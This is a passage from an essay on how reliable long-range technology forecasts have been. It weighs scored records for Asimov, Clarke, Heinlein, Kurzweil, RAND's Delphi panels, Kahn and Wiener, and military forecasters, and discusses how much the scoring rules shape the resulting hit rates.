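| Asimov | Technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% |
| Asimov | Difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% |
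| Asimov | Difficult, technology only, dated | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |
| Clarke | All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Clarke | Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% |
| Clarke | Difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% |
| Clarke | Difficult, technology only, dated | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% |
| Heinlein | All | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |
| Heinlein | Technology only | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% |
| Heinlein | Difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Heinlein | Difficult, technology only, dated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

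All three were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Of their remaining predictions, which were about the economy and culture, Asimov got 32 per cent right, Clarke 40 per cent and Heinlein 19 per cent. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* similarly found that, in his best-known forecasts, technology was relatively easy to foresee and human nature was not. The SF Encyclopedia's opposite judgment was about stories, not essays.

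Heinlein's poor record comes almost entirely from his most difficult predictions. On predictions rated 3 or below for difficulty, he and Asimov were each right 42 per cent of the time and Clarke 45 per cent. On the difficult ones, Heinlein was right on one of 17, while Asimov and Clarke did slightly better than they had on the easier ones. Their improvement may be chance, since the numbers are small. It may also reflect a fault in the ratings, because the scorers already knew what had happened, and knowing that a prediction came true can make it look either prescient or obvious.

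Asimov's most impressive hits come from 1964, when he was writing about 2014. He predicted that by then "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition in preparation. He also predicted that people would use a telephone's screen to see their callers and "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thinks this would have been an impressive prediction even in 2004.

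In the same set of forecasts, Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly "a foot or two off the ground". Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be "robot explorers dotted all over Mars", which the scorers took to mean by 1983. By then, two American landers had operated there. Clarke expected far too many machines too soon, but he was right that they would go before people, a point he made more carefully in 1950.

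The critic Gary Westfahl has listed the fallacies behind failed predictions in science fiction, and two of them fit Clarke's mistakes well. One is the belief that a new method will replace all the old ones. Clarke thought aircraft might one day carry even the bulkiest cargo, but ships still carry most of it. The other is the belief that anything expensive will become cheap enough for nearly everybody. Westfahl says prices do fall at first but then level off, as the price of a decent colour television did at about $200. A 1986 book by Clarke had everyday passengers flying at twice the speed of sound in 2019. Concorde had already been flying that fast for a decade, so his mistake was expecting ordinary passengers to be able to afford it.

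Heinlein's record shows that a writer can score hits without knowing anything about the future. He predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, which impressed Karnofsky until he found that Heinlein had also predicted that medicine would conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. Anyone who predicts both outcomes is sure of a hit rate of 50 per cent. Several of Heinlein's other hits were predictions that things that are probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

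### How much the numbers can bear

The strictest category contains too few predictions to prove much. Asimov got five out of six right, or 83 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying hit rates that fit the result, runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Clarke got six out of eleven, with an interval of 28 to 79 per cent, and Heinlein missed his only one, with an interval of 0 to 79 per cent. With samples this small, rescoring even one prediction matters a great deal. One of Clarke's hits, about people doing business from Bali as easily as from London, was in this category until the scorers lowered its difficulty from 4 to 3, a change Karnofsky disagreed with.

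Even when all predictions are counted, the intervals overlap, running from 32 to 58 per cent for Asimov, 41 to 52 for Clarke and 21 to 44 for Heinlein. Heinlein was probably the worst of the three, but the totals don't show whether Asimov or Clarke was better.

Arb's summary of the study gives somewhat higher figures than Karnofsky's: 57 per cent for Asimov, 48 for Clarke and 36 for Heinlein. Part of the difference could come from near misses, which count as half a hit on the 2-1-0 scale but which Karnofsky excludes. Half credit would change his figures to 45, 47 and 34 per cent, closing some of the gap for Clarke and Heinlein but hardly any for Asimov. Full credit would bring Asimov only to 56 per cent, and it would raise Clarke to 54, well above the 48 in the summary. No single rule about near misses can produce all three figures, so the two sets of results must also use different selections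 of predictions. Karnofsky left out predictions with horizons of less than 30 years, and the scorers continued correcting their files after he had published.

The spreadsheet for Clarke contains another measure, in which each hit's score is its difficulty divided by five, times the base-10 logarithm of its horizon in years, times a weight of 1 for technology, 0.66 for the economy or 0.33 for culture. A technological hit of difficulty 3 at 33 years scores 0.6 × 1.52 × 1 = 0.91. Because of the logarithm, the same hit at 50 years would score only 12 per cent more. Misses score zero, so the total would favour whoever made the most predictions.

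The individual entries are more instructive than the totals. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the scorers usually assigned one, using the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. For a passage in Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* about surgeons operating on patients a world away, this gave a target year of 1997. Arb marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". But the book was explicitly about what would happen and not when, and Clarke gave no date for remote surgery, writing that the time would certainly come. The assigned deadline therefore tested him on timing, which he had declined to predict. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, though Clarke had also expected every hospital to have such a service, and that has not happened.

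The scorers were too generous with other entries. Clarke wrote in the same book that we "may one day" have machines that build solid objects "from the atoms upwards". The scorers counted this as a hit for 3D printing, though 3D printers do not build objects atom by atom.

A large share of the Clarke entries comes from his 1986 book *July 20, 2019*. Parts of it describe the future as if it had already happened, so some fiction got into the study despite the ban on it. In one sentence, a man called Halley Archer begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at the age of 92. Another compares unstable atoms to teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers". The scorers marked the first as a failed prediction about medicine and the second as a failed prediction of flying cars, though Clarke probably didn't mean either as a prediction.

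The same file splits a single sentence about the descendants of factory robots into at least five predictions. It scores four as right (undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and inspectors of nuclear plants) and one as wrong (companions). Entries taken from the same sentence are not independent, so Clarke's hit rate is more uncertain than the interval suggests.

Two more of the book's forecasts were marked down for being slightly early. It said that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities", which the scorers called a near miss. It also said that computers able to program computers would force thousands of programmers to retrain, which they called wrong. A scorer judging both against 2026 would be more generous. The scorers were right to hold the book to its own date, but a student choosing a career in 1986 would have learned something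 useful from both forecasts.

### "Fine", or rounded up

Karnofsky finds Asimov quite impressive, Heinlein unserious, and Clarke hard to judge but fairly solid. He says one could call the three together mediocre but not hopeless, and that they did about as well as a thoughtful person might do at "some random thing they tried to do". They were mostly guessing off the cuff, he argues, whereas today's AI forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and counter-arguments and have practised stating probabilities. He thinks these forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they turned out to be no better than Asimov's.

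He admits that he has no benchmark for "fine". Without one, the same score could reflect great insight or none, depending on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. Suppose that a well-informed person in 1964 would have given each of Asimov's 21 clear-cut difficult predictions one chance in ten. About two hits would then be expected, and luck alone would produce ten or more only about once in 80,000 tries. If the same person would have given each prediction an even chance, about ten hits would be expected without any special insight. The difficulty ratings are a rough substitute for those odds, but raters assigned them more than half a century later.

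Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists and scored none above 10 per cent, thinks Karnofsky was too generous in judging the writers' record "fine". Luu first objects that Karnofsky drops near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Karnofsky puts them in the same column as ambiguous cases, and counting that whole column as wrong gives 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. These figures are slightly too low, because Luu would leave out the truly ambiguous cases.

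Luu's second complaint is that many of the hits are not predictions. One is a set of questions about how computers might affect professional sport, such as whether the public would lose interest if results became more predictable. Another says that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, and neither could have turned out false. Luu would also reject predictions that a trend already under way will become a bit more important, for instance that pollution will become more apparent. The study itself describes the predictions as usually very vague and notes that almost none give a year by which a particular technology will pass a particular measure. Luu therefore objects to using these scores to support confidence in modern forecasts, which are often much more precise.

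Karnofsky's summary supports the charge of rounding up. He says Asimov got "about half" of his predictions right and later gives a 50 per cent hit rate, but the table shows 44 per cent for all predictions and 48 per cent for the difficult ones. He also ranks Asimov's hits above Clarke's, although Clarke has the higher rate in both categories. That ranking may be sound, but it rests on how much the hits impressed him rather than on a finding of the study.

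The scorers accept part of the criticism. Arb's data collector agreed that most of the entries are extremely far from modern forecasting questions, which are written so that nobody can argue about the answer. But strict readers make mistakes too. Gavin Leech, who helped run the study, says he very often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name. He says predictions from the 1950s have an "aura of preposterousness". His examples include Asimov's line about Mars and a rambling passage about altering genes so that diabetics could make their own insulin.

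Even on a severe reading, the three writers do not look clueless. Together they had 171 hits, 218 misses and 69 cases in between. If a fifth of the hits were excluded as too vague and every case in between was counted as a miss, they would still have been right about 32 per cent of the time. Luu accepts that they did significantly better than the futurists in the essay, even after a correction for near misses. But the study cannot support Karnofsky's step from these writers to today's forecasts of AI. He assumes that more effort and explicit probabilities make forecasts better. Luu replies that stating a probability does not help if the forecaster guessed the number on which the calculation depends. The records of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein cannot settle that, since none of them forecast in this way.

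### Would another scorer agree?

Heinlein published a list of predictions in the middle of the twentieth century, and people have disagreed about its accuracy ever since. Justin Rye, who has scored the predictions of each of the Big Three, found Heinlein's laughably inaccurate. Wright (2007), himself a science-fiction novelist, reviewed the same predictions in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* and called them bold and accurate. Luu thinks even Rye was too lenient.

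Much of the difficulty in scoring these predictions comes from their wording. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, "C.O.D.", and that it was yours when you paid for it. Arb's scorers took this to mean cheap commercial flights and marked it wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant only that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to pay for it, which would make him roughly right. Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar network with an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. The scorers first marked this right, then changed it to ambiguous after the same reader complained. The reader considered it a complete miss.

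Readers could trust a published score more if independent scorers regularly arrived at it. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tested in 2025 whether a language model could do so. Spicer gave a model an article that Asimov had written for the *Toronto Star*, in which Arb's readers had found 14 predictions. The model found 15, which together matched 10 of the 14, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had.

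The four predictions it missed were falling fertility, government policies against large families, a space station and a return to the Moon "in force". Spicer suspects that the model treated the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the others with similar predictions about space. The first model he tried, GPT-4o, was erratic, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article. The reasoning model o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17.

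Seven out of ten is weak evidence of agreement, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. The check was also not independent, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Before that, the model had generally scored more harshly than Arb, which mildly supports Luu. Collecting and scoring the original predictions took about eight weeks of work, while each run of the steadier model took about two minutes. That makes it practical to have several scorers mark the same text, and to do the same for writers nobody has yet examined.

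Predictions are also easier to score when they all concern the same date. In 1987 the Writers of the Future contest, founded by the science-fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard, collected predictions about 2012 from Asimov and a number of his colleagues and sealed them in a time capsule, which preserved the failures along with the successes. Asimov expected that, if there had been no nuclear war, there would be eight to ten billion people and widespread hunger. The population in 2012 was about 7.1 billion, so his estimate was too high. His prediction about hunger is harder to score, because more than 800 million people were undernourished, but they were a smaller share of humanity than in 1987. Many writers have published amused articles about the capsule, but apparently nobody has counted the hits and misses by a published rule.

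### Scoring the stories themselves

There appears to be no sound study of how often the predictions in science fiction come true. The closest figure is for Jules Verne. According to Kondrashov, in *How many of Jules Verne's predictions came true?*, experts have calculated that 64 of the 108 predictions in Verne's fiction, or 59 per cent, have been fulfilled. Kondrashov does not name the experts or say how they decided what was a prediction. The figure is also not a true hit rate, because a device in a story can come true but can never fail if it has no deadline, so the count can only rise.

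A much larger project is under way at HSE University in Moscow. Maibakh's *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction* describes a database of more than 1,300 technologies from over 100 books by authors from 17 countries. A language model listed the technologies in each book, and more than 20 people checked and coded the results. Each technology has a score from 1 (least likely to be realised) to 5 (already exists).

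Among writers with at least ten technologies, Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, has the highest average score, 3.94 for 16 technologies. Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, averages 3.52 for 27. Neal Stephenson supplied the most technologies, 105, but is not in the top five. Maibakh calls this part of the analysis "predictive accuracy" and suggests that a technical background and a near-future setting lead to higher scores.

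The scores measure how feasible an idea looks today, not how accurate the prediction was. A novelist who imagines a slightly better telephone will outscore one who imagines something new, so the scale comes close to ranking ideas by how easy they are to achieve. The researchers also told the language model to list at least five to ten technologies per hundred pages, which must have made it more likely to include trivial ones. They chose books published after 1990 to focus on predictions that have not yet come true, which excludes most of the science fiction old enough for its predictions to be checked.

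## Scored records and famous errors of engineers

Clarke made the best-known case against trusting experts on technology in the first two chapters of *Profiles of the Future*. He observes that competent people have repeatedly declared an invention impossible shortly before somebody made it work, and he sorts these mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a *failure of nerve*, experts have all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason correctly from the facts they have but do not allow for a vital one that is still undiscovered. He argues that experts make these mistakes because too much knowledge can clog the imagination. From this he draws his first law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible,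 he is very probably wrong. Clarke defines "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics.

His other two laws are less useful to anyone deciding whom to believe. The second is that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them, which is advice to researchers. The third is that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If so, sounding like magic is not evidence for or against a forecast.

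### Flight and space travel

Newcomb is one of Clarke's main examples of a failure of nerve. He calculated that doubling every dimension of a flying machine would give its wings four times the area but make it eight times as heavy, so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice the load. He concluded that birds can fly because they are small, and that a machine large enough to carry a man would need some new metal or new force. He overlooked that lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine with twice the load on its wings can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Newcomb also wondered how a pilot could ever land, since a machine that stopped in the air would fall. But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed a glider about two thousand times before he died in a crash in 1896.

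Another astronomer, William Pickering, made a similar mistake after the first aeroplanes had flown. The power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed. If 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, he reasoned, 100 miles per hour would take 470, so aeroplanes had no hope of racing against trains or cars. His arithmetic was right (30 × 2.5³ is 469), but he assumed that aeroplanes would keep the same shape. In 1912 a streamlined French monoplane passed 100 miles per hour with an engine of about 140 horsepower.

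Clarke thought that Newcomb had tried to reason about aerodynamics without understanding it. This diagnosis is sensible but does not fit Clarke's theory that experts go wrong by knowing too much. The Wright brothers knew far more about flight than Newcomb did, and they kept building. Wilbur Wright, however, made a famous mistake about timing. By his own account, he told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. He said the experience had made him distrust himself and give up prediction.

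The arguments against space travel also relied on calculations. In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford, calculated that each gram of a projectile needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth. Nitroglycerine, which he called the most violent explosive, supplies less than 1,500, so he concluded that it could not escape even with nothing to carry. Clarke replied that paraffin burned with liquid oxygen contains more energy per gram than nitroglycerine, and that the fuel does not have to escape anyway. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the Earth, and only the payload goes on. The Saturn V weighed about sixty times as much at launch as the payload it sent towards the Moon.

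In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons to take one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mechanics were correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel just holding itself up. In 1956, less than two years before the first satellite, the new Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called space travel "utter bilge", partly because he doubted that anyone would pay for it.

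Four of the people Clarke cites were astronomers and one was a chemist, so they are not a sample of engineers. The closest to a working engineer among his examples is Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had directed American wartime research. In December 1945 Bush told a Senate committee that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union flew one in August 1957, about twelve years later, which arguably counts as "many". The people who worked on rockets, such as Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Robert Goddard in the United States, had said for decades that space flight was possible.

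The famous denials therefore give little reason to distrust practitioners, but they don't show that practitioners should be believed either. Anyone who thought flight impossible was unlikely to spend years building gliders, so people working on a technology nearly always believe in it. Builders of perpetual-motion machines, which cannot work, were just as confident as the Wrights.

### What a list of blunders leaves out

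Clarke chose his examples because the experts were wrong, but his law covers every occasion on which distinguished scientists call something impossible. Testing it would require a count of the times they were right. Nobody has made that count, but there must be many such cases. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion. It has been right about every such proposal since, but no one writes books about the rejected inventors. Asimov noticed this problem and proposed a corollary to the law. He wrote that when the public rallies with great fervour round an idea that distinguished elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

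The two halves of the law also differ in how they can be tested. A single working machine refutes a claim that something is impossible, but no number of failures quite proves it. A claim that something is possible, with no date given, can be proved true but hardly ever false. So the "impossible" verdicts that history has settled are mostly wrong and the settled "possible" verdicts are mostly right, however good the scientists were.

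One could make an equally damaging list of science fiction's errors, with the failure to foresee small computers at the top. Many writers imagined enormous electronic brains. In Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953), starship navigators look up numbers in printed tables and enter them into the computer by hand. One exception was Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which put a networked machine with a screen in every home. Clarke put the transistor, which made small computers practical, on a list of inventions that nobody had expected. But some practitioners had been looking for it. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a solid-state amplifier in the 1920s, and Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the transistor appeared in 1947, had wanted an electronic replacement for mechanical switches since the 1930s.

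The strongest case for engineers as forecasters comes from the same field. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics* about integrated circuits, which hold many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a circuit lowers the cost of each one, because they share a package, until the circuit is so crowded that defects ruin too many circuits. So at any time, a certain number of components per circuit makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, and he forecast 65,000 components per circuit in 1975.

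Moore later recalled that the industry had managed nine doublings instead of ten, which would leave it at about half his figure. That is close for a forecast of a thousandfold increase. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. He had also predicted in his article that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, or at least to terminals connected to a central computer, and to portable communications equipment. Pohl's novel about a portable link to a distant computer began to appear the same year as the article, so a novelist following the trend could foresee much the same device. But Moore knew why the trend existed, so he could give a number and a date.

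Moore was not a neutral observer, since he helped found the chipmaker Intel in 1968. Companies later planned their products around his trend, which partly made the forecast come true. The forecast is also a single article, remembered because it was right. Anyone who cited it to defend engineers as forecasters would be picking cases that suit the argument, just as Clarke did.

### The panel with Asimov and Clarke on it

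In 1963 and 1964 RAND, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, asked a large group of experts about the next fifty years. The study popularized the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. After each round the researchers report the range of answers and the reasons for unusual ones, and the experts may revise their answers. The method is meant to keep the most outspoken participants from deciding the outcome.

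*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND study in which 82 of about 150 people invited took part, including 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and five writers. The appendix lists the science-fiction writers Asimov and Clarke among the participants. RAND published only combined answers, so the report doesn't show whether the writers did better than the engineers.

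The respondents worked in six panels, on science, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They estimated the year by which each development had an even chance of happening, and the researchers took the median. Opinions usually converged. For the correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010, with a median of 2000. This was a very good forecast, because in 2000 French doctors reported the first clear success of gene therapy, in infants born without a working immune system.

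Convergence can also reflect a change in the question. The median date for widespread use of drugs to alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 as Gordon and Helmer reworded the question, and they were unsure what had caused the shift. They also admitted that many questions were ambiguous and that respondents had often answered outside their own fields, which diluted the specialists' opinions.

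In the summary for 1984, a permanent base is operating on the Moon and people have flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000 people have landed on Mars, fusion power is a new source of energy, regional weather control is past the experimental stage, and a universal language has developed through automated communication. None of this happened. The panels expected some other changes too late. Newspapers reproduced electronically in the home appear only in the forecast for 2100. The population panel deliberately forecast fewer people than past growth implied, and its figure of 5.1 billion for 2000 was about a billion too low. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), written for RAND, pointed out that the world was already close to the 8 billion people the panel had expected in 2100.

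Theodore Gordon, one of the study's organisers, later reviewed its forecasts in *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016). He lists 13 that were on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, and five big misses. That would be a hit rate of 72 per cent, but he calls the review cursory, and it covers the panels unevenly. All 13 hits come from the science panel. The only forecast listed from the space panel is the Mars landing, which was a miss. The list omits the Moon base and the flights past Mars and Venus.

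A fair score would also have to treat the medians as even-chance dates, so a panel with a hit rate of 50 per cent would be perfectly calibrated. The respondents also gave dates by which they were 90 per cent confident, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away. For fusion power the median was 1986, so by this rule they would have been 90 per cent confident of having it by about 2004, but there is still no fusion power station.

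*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Long-range forecasts that somebody has scored

The most famous forecasting book of the period was *The Year 2000* (1967), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight people with scientific careers in industry and universities to rate each one on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" through "Okay", "Not Yet" and "Oops" to "What?". About 45 per cent averaged "Okay" or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communications,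 pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasting to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst rated.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, which might not mean that they expected that share to come true. But they called the less likely innovations on a second list even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities of about 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that they must therefore have given everything on the main list a probability above 83 per cent, and so were hugely overconfident. If they gave every forecast a probability of 0.9 and 45 per cent came true,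 their Brier score was 0.45. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

Kott and Perconti (2018), two research managers at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a far higher success rate. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they extracted 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with at least four judging each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale, or was in use even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

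On another measure, 66 of the 81 forecasts, or 81 per cent, were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also count 89 per cent as having pointed in a promising direction for research. That measure is too generous, since a forecast of fusion power would have met it for some seventy years. Kott and Perconti (2025) repeated the main result for NATO's staff college in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better".

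The study is less clearly about engineers than its setting suggests. Its five sources were a news magazine's compilation, a think-tank report, a book by the defence scholar Michael O'Hanlon, a project by Army officers, and a novel, *The War in 2020*, by the intelligence officer Ralph Peters. The novel supplied 12 of the statements. Kott and Perconti call some of its technologies uncannily accurate but decline to compare the forecasters, partly because a novelist's main purpose is to entertain. Peters put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while O'Hanlon correctly expected no such guns on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020.

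Kott and Perconti say their study's most serious limitation is that it did not count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee. Nearly every study of this kind has the same gap, and it matters for Clarke's theory. A list of things that will happen can be wrong only by including something that does not happen, so it can show that forecasters were too bold, but never that they were too cautious. The records of Kahn, Wiener and the RAND panels suggest that experts who agree to forecast are usually too hopeful about dates, which is the opposite of a failure of nerve, but they cannot show how often experts left out something important because they thought it impossible.

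Few other studies cover long horizons. In one, forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would do as well about one time in twenty. A larger study by Fye and colleagues in 2013 found that 38 or 39 per cent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Of the nine features of a forecast they examined, only the horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. This favours Moore's approach, though people may use quantitative methods mainly where a steady trend already makes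 forecasting easier.

Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this literature in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and had little reason to try hard because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. There was usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extension of past trends, to show how difficult the forecasts had been. The best-designed research he knew of was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but it concerned politics and economics, and few of its forecasts for ten or more years ahead had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005.

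Several of Muehlhauser's examples of vague wording come from the RAND study. Gordon counts its predictions of reliable weather forecasts and central data banks as correct. Muehlhauser asks how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable, and whether "wide access" to a data bank means access for thousands of people or billions. Strict scoring can also undervalue precise forecasts. One from 1972 put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. It would be scored as wrong, although it was far more useful than most of the forecasts that scorers have called right.

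### Luu's futurists and insiders

To find out which methods of prediction work, Luu took a list of well-known futurists from Wikipedia, so as not to choose them by reputation for accuracy, and graded those whose old predictions were clear enough. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu found nobody on the list with a good record and looked elsewhere for a contrast. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who published predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, scored 50 per cent, or four and a half out of nine.

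Luu was even more impressed by memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s, which became public through a legal case against the company. Nathan Myhrvold wrote one in 1993 and Bill Gates another in 1995. The executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and might become more important than any operating system. Luu considers their overall picture about as accurate as Yegge's and much more ambitious. But the memos give no definite dates for their predictions, so Luu could not calculate a hit rate.

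Luu credits the insiders' success to deep knowledge of the particular subject, a constant supply of information from inside large companies, and a habit of studying their own mistakes. The futurists, in Luu's account, applied one or two big ideas to everything and knew each subject only superficially. Kaku made the engineers' case himself in *Visions* (1997), saying that most popular predictions came from writers, including science-fiction writers, who merely consume technology. He based his own predictions on interviews with more than 150 scientists, but Luu graded about half the book and found hardly any of them correct. Kaku is a physicist, but neither his training nor his interviews gave him a specialist's understanding of computer chips.

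Kurzweil complicates the distinction between engineers and everyone else. He is an engineer with successful inventions in machine reading and speech recognition, and he later worked at Google. But he forecast almost everything, from medicine to economic growth, by assuming that progress would keep accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

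Kurzweil also expected the growth of computing power itself to speed up. Luu says Kurzweil got this result by fitting a curve to figures for silicon chips plus one much older machine, which bent the curve upwards. For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could make chips faster without making them hotter. Engineers could see that this was about to end, and Luu remembers that even undergraduate courses discussed it. Kurzweil extrapolated from the shape of the graph and ignored the physical mechanism behind it. Moore also extrapolated, but he based his forecast on how chips were made and what they cost.

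This is a plausible account of how expertise helps, but the comparison cannot establish it. Luu admits choosing the insiders from memory, which may have biased the selection because people remember forecasters who were right. Nobody has counted the well-informed insiders who were wrong. Luu gives one example, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Luu thinks Ballmer had information as good as that of the executives who wrote the memos. In Yegge's defence, Luu says that Yegge kept making accurate predictions after Luu first noticed him. That is better evidence than the original nine predictions, which are so few that his underlying hit rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 77 per cent. Yegge was also mostly predicting his own industry over a few years, while the futurists were often predicting the whole of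 society over decades.

### One forecaster, four scores

Kurzweil's record shows how much a hit rate depends on the scorer. He has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Admirers repeated this figure and pointed to a list of his predictions on Wikipedia, but Luu found that only 7 per cent of the predictions on that list were right.

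Other people reached figures in between. Karnofsky cites a 2013 project that assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009. It found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false, a hit rate of roughly 50 per cent. A 2020 follow-up assessed his 1999 predictions about 2019. It found 52 per cent flatly false, and the false and weakly false predictions outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one, a hit rate of a little over 25 per cent.

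The scores differ partly because some scorers gave partial credit, while a strict scorer would not count "weakly true" or "a year or two off", and partly because the scorers used different lists of predictions. They also depend on how far ahead the predictions looked. The assessments of 2013 and 2020 both examined Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, and his hit rate fell by about half between the ten-year predictions and the twenty-year ones. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine, too aggressive but with notable hits. Luu thinks Kurzweil should have learned from his failures and did not. Both descriptions fit the results for 2009 and 2019, and a reader who saw only the score of 86 or only the score of 7 would badly misjudge him.

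### Why the hit rates do not make a league table

Yegge's score of 50 per cent, against 32 to 47 per cent for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, does not show that engineers predict better than novelists. The same comparison would put the three novelists well ahead of Kurzweil, and the military forecasts, which a novelist helped write, ahead of everyone.

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
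|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology for 2020 | 20–29 years | Ready anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health care | 30 years | Occurred, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Yegge on computing | Mostly 5–10 years | True as written, with half credit | 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener | 33 years | Average rating of "Okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, long-term | 11 years or more | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
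| Kurzweil, graded by Luu | Various | True as written | 7% |

Differences in scoring rules alone could explain much of the gap between 76 and 14 per cent. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the stated year. Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005. The horizon was 30 years, so the technology had to arrive between 2011 and 2029, and the forecast would fail for being too cautious. Kott and Perconti would give it full marks because the technology was ready by 2020.

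Scorers also altered what they scored. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess and removed qualifications, so that "possible by 2020 if research succeeds" became "available by 2020". Arb kept many vague predictions. No study in the table measured how difficult each prediction was against what informed people expected at the time. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets he has settled, mostly by betting against extravagant claims made by others. His record shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but it doesn't show that he can predict the next great invention.

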